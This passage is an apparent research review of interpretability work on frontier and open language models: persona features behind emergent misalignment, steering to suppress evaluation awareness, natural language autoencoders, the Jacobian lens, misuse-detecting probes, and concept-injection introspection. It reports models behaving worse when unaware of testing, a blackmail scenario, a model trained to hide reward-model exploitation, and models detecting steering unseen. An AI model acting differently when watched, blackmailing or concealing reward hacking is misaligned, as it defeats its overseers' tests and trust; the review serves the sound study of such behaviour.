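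*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, mostly because the training responses differed in length. The paper also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of it.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model whose activations only OpenAI can read. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on its middle layer and ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, then steered the model with each to see which changed its behaviour.

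Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most effective, named "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model examined. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The team limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

They also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding bad answers. Its chains of thought sometimes mentioned another persona, such as a "bad boy". This fits the account from GPT-4o, but what o3-mini writes about itself doesn't show that it has the same feature as GPT-4o.

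OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the features that had become less active. One is most active at the start of the assistant's replies and resembles ChatGPT's usual explanatory tone. Restoring it lowered both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. But many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little to make the original model malicious when suppressed. Losing the helpful persona and gaining a toxic one therefore seem to have different effects, which a single misalignment direction would combine.

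The main result has since appeared outside OpenAI. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared SAE features in four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception became more active, and features for the assistant's identity became less active. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The team also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Small and large models both train on such stories, which may be why similar features appear in both.

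### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Researchers can also look for personas without making a misaligned model first. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues computed *persona vectors* for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their "evil" vector was the difference between a model's activations under system prompts for evil behaviour and its activations under prompts for the opposite. They found that narrow fine-tuning moves a model along such vectors and argued that this can explain emergent misalignment.

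Li and colleagues dispute that emergent misalignment is a general switch to an evil persona. They found that a fine-tuned model behaves worst on prompts whose activations, before fine-tuning, are close to those of the training data. Across four models, the correlation between this distance and malice averaged −0.75. When they instead told the original models to be evil, it averaged −0.08, which they take as evidence against such a switch. However, the second average includes −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma. The instruction affected the models quite differently, and in Olmo it produced a pattern much like the one after fine-tuning.

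*The Assistant Axis* (2026) starts instead from the model's default persona. It compares activations when a model acts as an assistant with activations when it plays other roles, in open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The resulting direction tracks how closely the model keeps to that persona. Certain prompts push a model away from the assistant end of this direction, and the model can also drift away during ordinary conversations.

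Even within one model, this direction depends on the language used to measure it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built the axis for Qwen3-32B in 30 other languages and compared each with the English one. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.89 with each other, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap between Swahili and English. A monitor built from English conversations could therefore miss part of the drift in a Swahili one.

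### One mechanism or several descriptions

The four kinds of direction come from different models and different contrasts:

| Finding | Models | Contrast | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared misalignment direction | Qwen 2.5 14B | Misaligned and aligned answers | Induces or reduces misalignment |
| Persona features | GPT-4o | SAE features before and after fine-tuning | Induces or suppresses misalignment |
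| Persona vectors | 7B and 8B chat models | Opposite system prompts | Strengthens or weakens a trait |
| Assistant axis | 27B to 70B chat models | Assistant and other roles | Strengthens or weakens the default persona |

The first two may describe the same change at different levels of detail. Suppose fine-tuning raises a toxic-persona feature by $a$ and lowers an assistant feature by $b$. If $v_T$ and $v_A$ are their directions, the difference of means before and after fine-tuning is roughly

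$$a v_T - b v_A + \text{other changes}$$

Steering with this sum does several things at once, so a single direction in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and ten or more features in GPT-4o could come from the same kind of change. The findings are also consistent with the two models using different mechanisms that happen to produce similar behaviour.

Researchers could test this by building all four kinds of direction in one of Vetter and colleagues' open models. A high cosine similarity between two directions would suggest that they are related, but Wollschläger and colleagues' refusal experiments show that geometry alone isn't enough to establish this. A more informative test is to remove one direction, then measure whether the model still represents the other and whether steering along that other direction still works.

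## Experiments inside laboratories on their own frontier models

Most of the experiments so far used models that anyone can download. Developers can run the same methods on their closed models. Anthropic looked for SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI looked for persona features in GPT-4o. Developers now also use these methods in safety tests before a release and to monitor user requests.

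### Steering against evaluation awareness

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with each major release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the first for which the company used interpretability tools. The model behaved well in safety tests but often recognised them as tests, so the company wanted to know how it would behave if it didn't recognise them.

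*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's researchers found Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations during post-training, and that SAE features related to evaluations activated more often. When the researchers steered the model along these features, and along directions from paired sentences that call a scenario fictional or real, it mentioned being tested less often and in some cases gave more misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum post, puts the rise in misaligned behaviour at 0% to 8%.

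Such a rise could mean that the model had behaved well because it recognised the test, or that steering damaged it. Researchers usually check for damage by steering with random vectors of the same length, but Bonás and colleagues' shuffled-label control showed that this check can be weak.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic built the directions for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. At every layer, the researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt that says the model is being tested and a matched control prompt. They added these vectors at every layer, scaled so that a strength of 1 equals the average length of an activation at the middle layer. A strength of 0.1 generally left the text coherent.

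The relative push $r$ was therefore about 0.1 at the middle layer. Each addition stays in the residual stream, so ten additions in the same direction would together be as long as a typical middle-layer activation, unless later layers counteract them. The total push depends on the number of layers, which Anthropic doesn't disclose, so outsiders can't calculate how strongly to steer an open model to match it.

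In the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran nine alignment tests at steering strengths from 0 to −0.1. The model showed noticeable evaluation awareness without steering in only three of them. In those three, stronger steering steadily lowered both the awareness the model expressed in words and a measure of awareness in its activations. This shows that the steering vectors affect evaluation awareness as intended, which is a separate question from whether the model then behaves worse.

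Anthropic continued this line of work with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the company looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in the model's activations and tested whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the card, says that an automated search of training transcripts for unusually strong feature activations found episodes of manipulation and of getting around security. It also reports that positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions.

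These audits don't establish a trend across Claude models, because Anthropic built the directions for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differently, and because a model that shows little awareness of being tested has little of that awareness to suppress.

Researchers also can't directly observe whether Claude believes it is being tested. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026) by training a model to behave differently in tests. The model uses Python type hints (notes in code about what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. A steering vector suppressed its evaluation awareness and made it act as if deployed. So the technique can work when researchers already know how the model behaves in deployment, but a deliberately trained habit may be easier to suppress than one that developed in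 ordinary training.

### Activations turned into text

A steering vector requires someone to decide in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which don't. An NLA resembles an SAE, but it passes each activation through a written description instead of a list of features. One copy of the model reads an activation $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A second copy reads only those paragraphs and produces a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second reconstruct $h$ well. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

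$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. To start from readable text, the researchers trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of text, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to be using a hidden code.

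The team trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each at a layer two-thirds of the way up, and tested them on five tasks with known answers. In all three models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification task. This NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tasks. Because the three NLAs had different training budgets and settings, the team warns against concluding that activations in larger models are harder to reconstruct but easier to put into useful words.

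NLAs also often produced false claims, and the rate stayed about the same during training. For example, a description of a text about Korean history might name a source that the text never mentions. Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true than claims that appeared once. But the researchers could check only claims about the input text, so it is an assumption that the same patterns hold for claims about what the model is "thinking".

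They therefore looked for independent evidence in each case that mattered:

| Behaviour of Opus 4.6 | Explanation from the NLA | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An early version answered an English prompt in Russian | The model took the user for a Russian speaker | Training data with prompts translated into English and replies left in the original language |
| It reported 491 when a rigged tool returned 492 | It had already worked out the answer | A trace through SAE features showed the earlier answer outweighing the tool's |
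| It gave even numbers when asked for odd ones, under a system prompt that rewarded even ones | It knew that even numbers earned a reward | Steering from "reward" to "penalty" produced more odd numbers than a random vector did |

The Russian case is the most convincing, because the researchers used the NLA to find faulty data that they could then inspect. The last case is less convincing, since the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the team couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

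For that last case, they edited the NLA's text, converted both versions back into activations and steered with the difference, much as Vitenko had done to make Qwen3 models check their work less. They tried the same edit on a rhyme that Opus 4.6 had planned, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, and it worked about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with one built from the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6, but consistently made Haiku 3.5 switch to "mouse". This difference may not be due to model size, because earlier work had already located the layer where Haiku 3.5 plans its rhyme, while in Opus 4.6 they used the layer at which they had trained the NLA.

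### Measuring what the model doesn't say

To measure unspoken evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each response by Opus 4.6. They counted a response as aware if any of the descriptions referred to a test. Two people agreed with the automated grader on 97% of 186 descriptions.

This rule flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic never raised the measured rate and usually lowered it.

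The percentages say little about how strongly the model suspects a test. If each token independently has a chance $p$ of being flagged, the chance that a response counts as aware is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

so a rate of 4% corresponds to $p$ of about 0.08%, and 20% to about 0.45%. Sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise both rates without any change in the model. The measure also missed awareness that was in plain sight. In a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote that it might be in a test more often than the NLA detected it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply thousands of tokens long.

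NLAs did well in a test where the researchers knew what there was to find. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents with access to an NLA could work out the cause of the model's odd behaviour without seeing its training data. SAEs didn't reliably help the agents do this. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the model, but the output of one trained two-thirds of the way up never included any mention of reward models.

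### A small workspace in Claude

Two months later, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented a cheaper way to read activations. The logit lens, which Billa used to predict steering, treats an activation partway through the model as if it were the last one. The *Jacobian lens* first corrects for what the remaining layers usually do. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measure how a tiny change to the activation at token $t$ changes the last layer's activation at that token and later ones, and average over many texts:

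$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the output matrix $W_U$ gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The activation makes the model more likely to say the highest-scoring words, now or later. Each word also has its own direction at each layer, which researchers can add, remove or swap for another.

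For example, Claude answers "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens shows it partway through the model. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changes the answer to "6".

Most experiments in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers repeated key ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They use *J-space* to mean the part of an activation that a few word directions can express. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in activations but has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, then swapped part of that item's vector for the matching part of another's. Swapping only the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers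 in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, which holds about 93% of the vector's variance, did so in 5%. The paper also reports that without its J-space, the model still wrote fluently but could do almost no multi-step reasoning.

The J-space holds so little of the variance that CKA between Sonnet 4.5 and a small model might be barely affected if the small model had no such structure.

The study also includes a blackmail experiment, in which the effect on behaviour is easier to assess than in the system cards. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs over six prompts, and in 71% of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". Mentions of a test fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. In most of the other runs, it still declined on ethical grounds.

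Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda accepts the main claims but calls this experiment confounded, because removing the direction for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word. When the model writes "this is a test", the sentence becomes part of its input and affects its later behaviour. The change in behaviour might therefore come from the missing sentence rather than from a change in what the model recognises.

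Nanda still expects some real effect, because the original model didn't blackmail anyone even when it wrote nothing about a test. Based on the published rates, roughly 52 of the 180 original runs didn't mention a test. If the missing sentence were the whole explanation, these runs should have led to blackmail about as often as the altered ones (7.2%), and the chance of seeing none in 52 would be about 2%. This suggests an effect beyond the missing sentence, though runs from the same prompt aren't independent, and the original model may have left out the sentence when it had some other reason to decline. A further control would be to remove 30 unrelated words and see whether the model still never attempts blackmail.

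### The lens on open models

Nanda and two junior researchers also tried the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They could reproduce some of the findings:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing the item the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Distinct bands of layers | Similar, but less clean |
| Intermediate concepts in other languages and in misspelt words | Reproduced |
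| Facts that take two steps to recall | Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Planned rhymes and mental arithmetic | Not reproduced |

Nanda thinks the failures could come from mistakes or from a less capable model. A model that can't do a sum without writing out the steps has no intermediate result for the lens to show. The two-step facts may have been too easy because they used pairs like France and Paris, which lie close together in the model.

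The lens's output also depends on the model's vocabulary, because the lens can show only concepts that have their own token. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the output when the model read ambiguous sentences. A model with a mostly English vocabulary might represent the same concept without the lens being able to show it.

A reader's comment on the forum version of the review describes a stricter test, which used the lens to detect when Qwen2.5-7B silently follows a hint. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a classifier that only counts words, a smaller gap than the margin the commenter had set in advance. This fits Nanda's view that the lens is good for suggesting explanations and less useful for confirming them.

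Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues write that they don't know how the workspace changes with model size, but their results include one hint. When they told Claude models to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept tended to appear in the lens more often in the larger models.

### Probes on live traffic

Google and Anthropic also use probes to catch people who try to misuse their models. A second language model could read every conversation instead, but that can be expensive. The text classifiers in Anthropic's earlier system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A probe adds almost nothing to that cost because it uses activations that the model has already computed.

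In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Training on long prompts would have fixed this, but it cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

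A made-up example shows how length causes trouble. Suppose a request for malware takes up 20 tokens, each of which scores +10, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. The probe flags a prompt if its total score is above zero. The table compares three ways to combine the token scores:

| Method | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.2 | −0.98 | −1.00 |
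| Weighted average, with 150 times the weight on harmful tokens | 9.7 | 1.5 | −0.68 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The plain average misses the request as soon as there is enough harmless text around it. An *attention probe* learns which tokens to weight more heavily, and this only delays the problem. In practice, Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes also raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Their MultiMax probe takes the maximum instead:

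$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_j \; v_k \cdot y_j$$

where $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small network has processed it, and each of the $H$ vectors $v_k$ looks for its own kind of evidence.

Taking the maximum token score makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores high enough to trigger an alarm, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens will trigger one 0.01% of the time, and a harmless prompt of 100,000 tokens about 10% of the time. Another of their probes compromises by computing a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and taking the highest average.

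The best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error measure penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. In a combined system, the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Flash. This system made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone while sending about 8% of prompts to Flash, though the error bars are wide.

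Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. Jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remain harder for the probes than single plain requests, and the probes do little against attackers who keep adapting until they succeed. A better way of combining tokens solved the problem of long inputs, but the other changes in input also required more varied training data, as Kumar's deception probes on open models did.

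Anthropic's newer system also uses a probe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4. It reads all the layers, whereas Google's reads one in the middle. The probe did almost as well against jailbreaks as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than a smaller classifier. The best system screened conversations with the probe, and for suspicious ones it averaged the probe's score with a small classifier's. This system withstood attacks better than a group of text classifiers that used more compute.

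These are the clearest cases of a small-model method that works in a frontier model. A linear probe on Sonnet 4 is the same kind of probe that Marks and Tegmark trained on LLaMA-2. But the companies trained new probes on their own models, with a great deal of labelled data, so the method could work without any particular direction carrying over from a small model. Harmful requests are also easier to label than lies, because the evidence is in the prompt and doesn't depend on what the model believes.

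### Google DeepMind's doubts about SAEs

More elaborate methods have a weaker record. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on SAE features did worse than simple linear probes. The team also reported that most interpretability techniques work poorly on large models, agents and long reasoning. It proposed a "pragmatic vision" for the field, in which researchers judge methods by how well they perform on tasks that stand in for real safety problems. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which reviews that proposal, cites the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as an example of such a task.

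Anthropic's own results partly agree, since SAEs didn't help its auditing agents. SAE features did, however, supply directions for the Sonnet 4.5 audit and evidence for several of the NLA's explanations. Length is also a problem for NLAs. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Agents often produce longer transcripts, and anyone who samples only a few tokens may miss the one that matters. Probes and the Jacobian lens use little enough compute to run on every token.

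### Checks from outside

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude or Gemini. The companies also choose which audits and examples to publish, and they are more likely to publish a striking example than a search that found nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do report many failures, including the awareness their measure missed and the behaviour that disappeared in the public version of Opus 4.6. This makes their successes more believable, but it doesn't show how often an audit with NLAs finds nothing useful.

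The methods are easier to check than the findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for several open models. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, which some academic groups could manage. The Jacobian lens needs much less compute. It works nearly as well with 10 short texts as with 1,000, and anyone can try it on Qwen in a web browser through Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*. *JLence*, one person's reimplementation, runs the experiments on a Mac with Qwen and Gemma models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Nanda fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model in about an hour on eight GPUs, and it seemed to work reasonably well, although Nanda didn't check it carefully.

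None of the studies repeated its experiment on a smaller model from the same family with the same training. Comparisons among Haiku, Sonnet and Opus come closest, but Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes, and the models also differ in age and training. Researchers can already use the Jacobian lens to compare open Qwen models of different sizes. Anthropic could run the same tests on its own models, but it would have to disclose their sizes before anyone could plot those results against model size.

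## Introspection found in frontier models and sought in smaller ones

Researchers found truth and refusal directions in open models before looking for them in larger or closed ones, but they first tested introspection on Anthropic's closed Claude models. Researchers then repeated that experiment on open models to see whether a model has to be as large as Claude, or trained like Claude, to get the same result.

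Introspection here means that a model correctly reports something about its own internal state. A model's claims about its internal state are poor evidence of introspection, because it can imitate the people who describe their thoughts in its training text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem with *concept injection*, in which the researcher creates the internal state that the model then has to report.

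### The experiment on Claude

Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words. The vector for "bread" is the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about bread", minus the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Lindsey added a word's vector at one layer from just before the question until the end of the reply.

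An AI judge counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, said there was an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model steered towards "bread" may start talking about bread, and could then infer from its own text that something was wrong. Llama 3.3 70B may have corrected itself under steering in this way. Asking a yes-or-no question also helps, because a push towards "bread" can make a model say it is thinking about bread, but doesn't by itself explain why it says yes when asked about an injection.

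In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded at detecting injected concepts in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models falsely reported one. Injecting the same concept vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions whose answer is no. Opus 4.1 noticed no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector injected at four times the usual strength, and then it noticed only 9 in 100.

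The seven other Claude models did worse, and their scores didn't closely follow their general capability. Post-training clearly mattered. Models that had only been pretrained often falsely reported injections, and none scored above zero once Lindsey subtracted the false alarms. Some older models did better when Anthropic had trained them not to refuse requests, although others trained this way produced many false alarms. Opus's success could therefore come from its size, Anthropic's post-training or both.

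### One Llama, two results

One independent researcher tested Llama 3.1 405B, the largest openly available Llama, by injecting two concepts, love and all-caps text, at layer 84 of 126 and at five strengths. None of the 400 replies met all four criteria. At low strengths the text was coherent but the concept didn't appear, and at high strengths the model named the concept in the middle of gibberish. Three other layers between 70 and 100 gave the same result. The researcher suspected that Anthropic's post-training makes the difference, but also noted that the test covered only two concepts and that rounding the weights to 8 bits, which was necessary to fit the model on rented hardware, may have disturbed its activations.

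*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a positive result from the same model. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts at eight layers. With injections at layer 30, 31.7% of Llama's coherent replies included a claim to detect an injection, and 12.9% named the right concept. No such claim appeared in 50 trials without an injection. Their scoring was more lenient, since it left out incoherent replies and didn't require the model to report the injection before naming the concept.

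The choice of layer may explain much of the disagreement. The first researcher chose layer 84 partly because it matched the relative depth that worked best in Claude. Lederman and Mahowald found the strongest effect at layer 30, about a quarter of the way up, and a much weaker one in the later layers. At layer 80, the closest they tested to layer 84, Llama named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent replies. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes, with a 6% chance of none, even under the lenient scoring. Copying a setting from a frontier model to an open one can evidently hide an effect, just as copying one from a small model to a large one can.

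### Detecting without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald also studied Qwen3-235B, and up to 53.9% of its coherent replies reported an injection. When the model named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the injected concept was. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones could take over 40. Stopping the steering at the end of the prompt hardly changed detection, but for injections in the later layers, it made mentions of the right concept much less frequent.

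They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without access to what it is, and that the right word comes up later because steering keeps pushing the model towards it. Lindsey also kept steering during the reply, which could explain part of Opus's success at naming concepts.

Some of the detection is a general tendency to say yes to odd questions. At one of the better settings, an injection made Qwen claim in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself. At many other layers, though, it was just as likely to say that *another* model had received one.

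### A signal that doesn't reach the reply

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) fixed the text of a conversation's first turn in advance and steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed that turn. They then removed the steering vector and asked the model about an injection, so it had to rely on the activations stored from the first turn.

The model nearly always denied that an injection had occurred. An injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, a change too small to notice by reading replies. But the logit lens showed a clear difference between runs with and without an injection at layers 58 to 62 of 64. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% in those layers, then fell sharply in the last few. Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in both of their models when the replies denied an injection.

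Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document that explains how a model could access its earlier activations and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but was still only 0.8% without one. The model also became better at picking the injected concept from a list of nine, so the document did more than make the model say "yes" more often. However, injections also shifted its answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some prompts, those answers shifted more than the answer about injection.

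The document had the opposite effect on another model. The table shows balanced accuracy at telling whether there had been an injection:

| Model | Without the document | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Researchers who used only the first prompt would conclude that the larger model is better at introspection, and those who used only the second would conclude the opposite. The wording of the contrast similarly affected apparent trends in evaluation awareness.

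### Evidence carriers and gates

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, looked for the components behind detection in Gemma 3 27B. They describe two stages. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of features, called *evidence carriers*, each respond weakly to a change in some direction. Together they suppress a smaller set of later features, the *gates*, which make the model answer "no" by default. When the team reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depends mostly on other, later parts of the model.

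The gates are much weaker in the pretrained version of Gemma, which reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. To find out which stage of training changes this, Macar and colleagues tested copies of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 saved at different stages. After training on example conversations, the model still reported injections more often when there were none. It first distinguished injections from their absence after *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. When the team trained the earlier copy themselves, 5,000 such pairs were enough, and pairs from any one subject area worked to some extent. Training on the better replies alone didn't work. Some form of introspective detection can therefore arise without anything specific to Anthropic's training.

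Refusal training also holds the reports back. Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had described, and measured Gemma again at a fairly low injection strength:

| | Original | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detects an injection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Detects it and names the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| False alarms | 0% | 7.3% |

The model detected injections six times as often, and it still named the right concept in about 40% of detections. This fits the idea that refusal training affects whether the model reports an injection more than how well it can identify the injected concept. Four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave similar results. A 27-billion-parameter model with one direction removed thus names injected concepts about as often as Opus 4.1 did, although it sometimes reports injections that didn't happen and the scoring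 wasn't identical.

Detection also varies by concept. At a higher strength, the unmodified Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time but never detected "monuments". In a test with only two concepts, like the one on Llama 405B, a model can easily miss both even if it detects others.

These results matter for safety tests in which developers steer a model to suppress its evaluation awareness. If the model can detect the steering without mentioning it, the transcript won't show that the test was compromised. Macar and colleagues cite Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy.

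### Is it introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that success in concept-injection trials shows only that a model can detect when something is unusual. In Lindsey's trials, "someone changed my activations" is true whenever "my current state is odd" is true, and false whenever it is false, so a model's accuracy can't show which of the two it is detecting. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they leave the model's activations unchanged but tell it in the prompt that it is obsessed with some concept.

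Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B passed the original detection test with few false alarms, but they also labelled many obsession trials as injections. When the options included a manipulated prompt, Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely passed the first test and failed the second.

Singh and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models can introspect, but they think passing the harder test wouldn't be enough to show it. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually long would detect many injections, but few people would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model has a separate representation *about* its own state, and they regard the work on evidence carriers and gates as a first step.

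*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspective. By Lindsey's definition, a report is introspective if it depends on the internal change, doesn't go through the model's own text, and isn't just the injected content put into words. The disagreement is more about what "introspection" should require than about what the models did. Lindsey's paper also includes a test closer to the one Singh and colleagues ask for, in which Claude models had to copy a sentence while reporting a thought injected over the same words. All of them did well above chance. This shows that they can keep an injected concept separate from the text. It doesn't show that they can tell an injection from a strange prompt, which is a harder test that outsiders can't run on Claude.

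As in other steering experiments, random vectors of the same length may be too weak a control, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) calls for controls that damage the model as much as the concept vector does. It is also uncertain how much detecting an artificial injection has in common with reporting a state that arises naturally. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found a moderate overlap between the attention heads involved in the two tasks.

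In December 2026, Shiller's *LLM Introspection* reviewed a year of this research and reran the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that much of what looks like introspection can be explained without it. Models also deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AIs, which lowers their scores regardless of what they can detect. Shiller argues that because open models show similar behaviour for ordinary reasons, researchers with access to the closed models now have to show that theirs are different.

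### Separating size, post-training and measurement

Opus differs from the open models in all three respects at once, and each needs its own experiment:

| Possible cause | Experiment that would isolate it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Models of one family with the same post-training, and a new search for the best layer, strength and prompt at each size | Qwen3-235B detects more than Gemma 3 27B, but the families differ |
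| Post-training | Saved copies from each stage of training, at several sizes | Detection appears with preference training in a 32B OLMo |
| Measurement | Strict scoring, detection alone and the logit lens, all on the same trials | Qwen 32B denies injections that the lens reveals |

The measurement problem is the easiest to fix. A success under the strict criteria requires meeting all of them, so a model that detects 30% of injections but can't name any scores zero, the same as one that detects nothing. Anthropic could report Opus's rate on each criterion, along with its results on the obsession trials, without disclosing the model's size.

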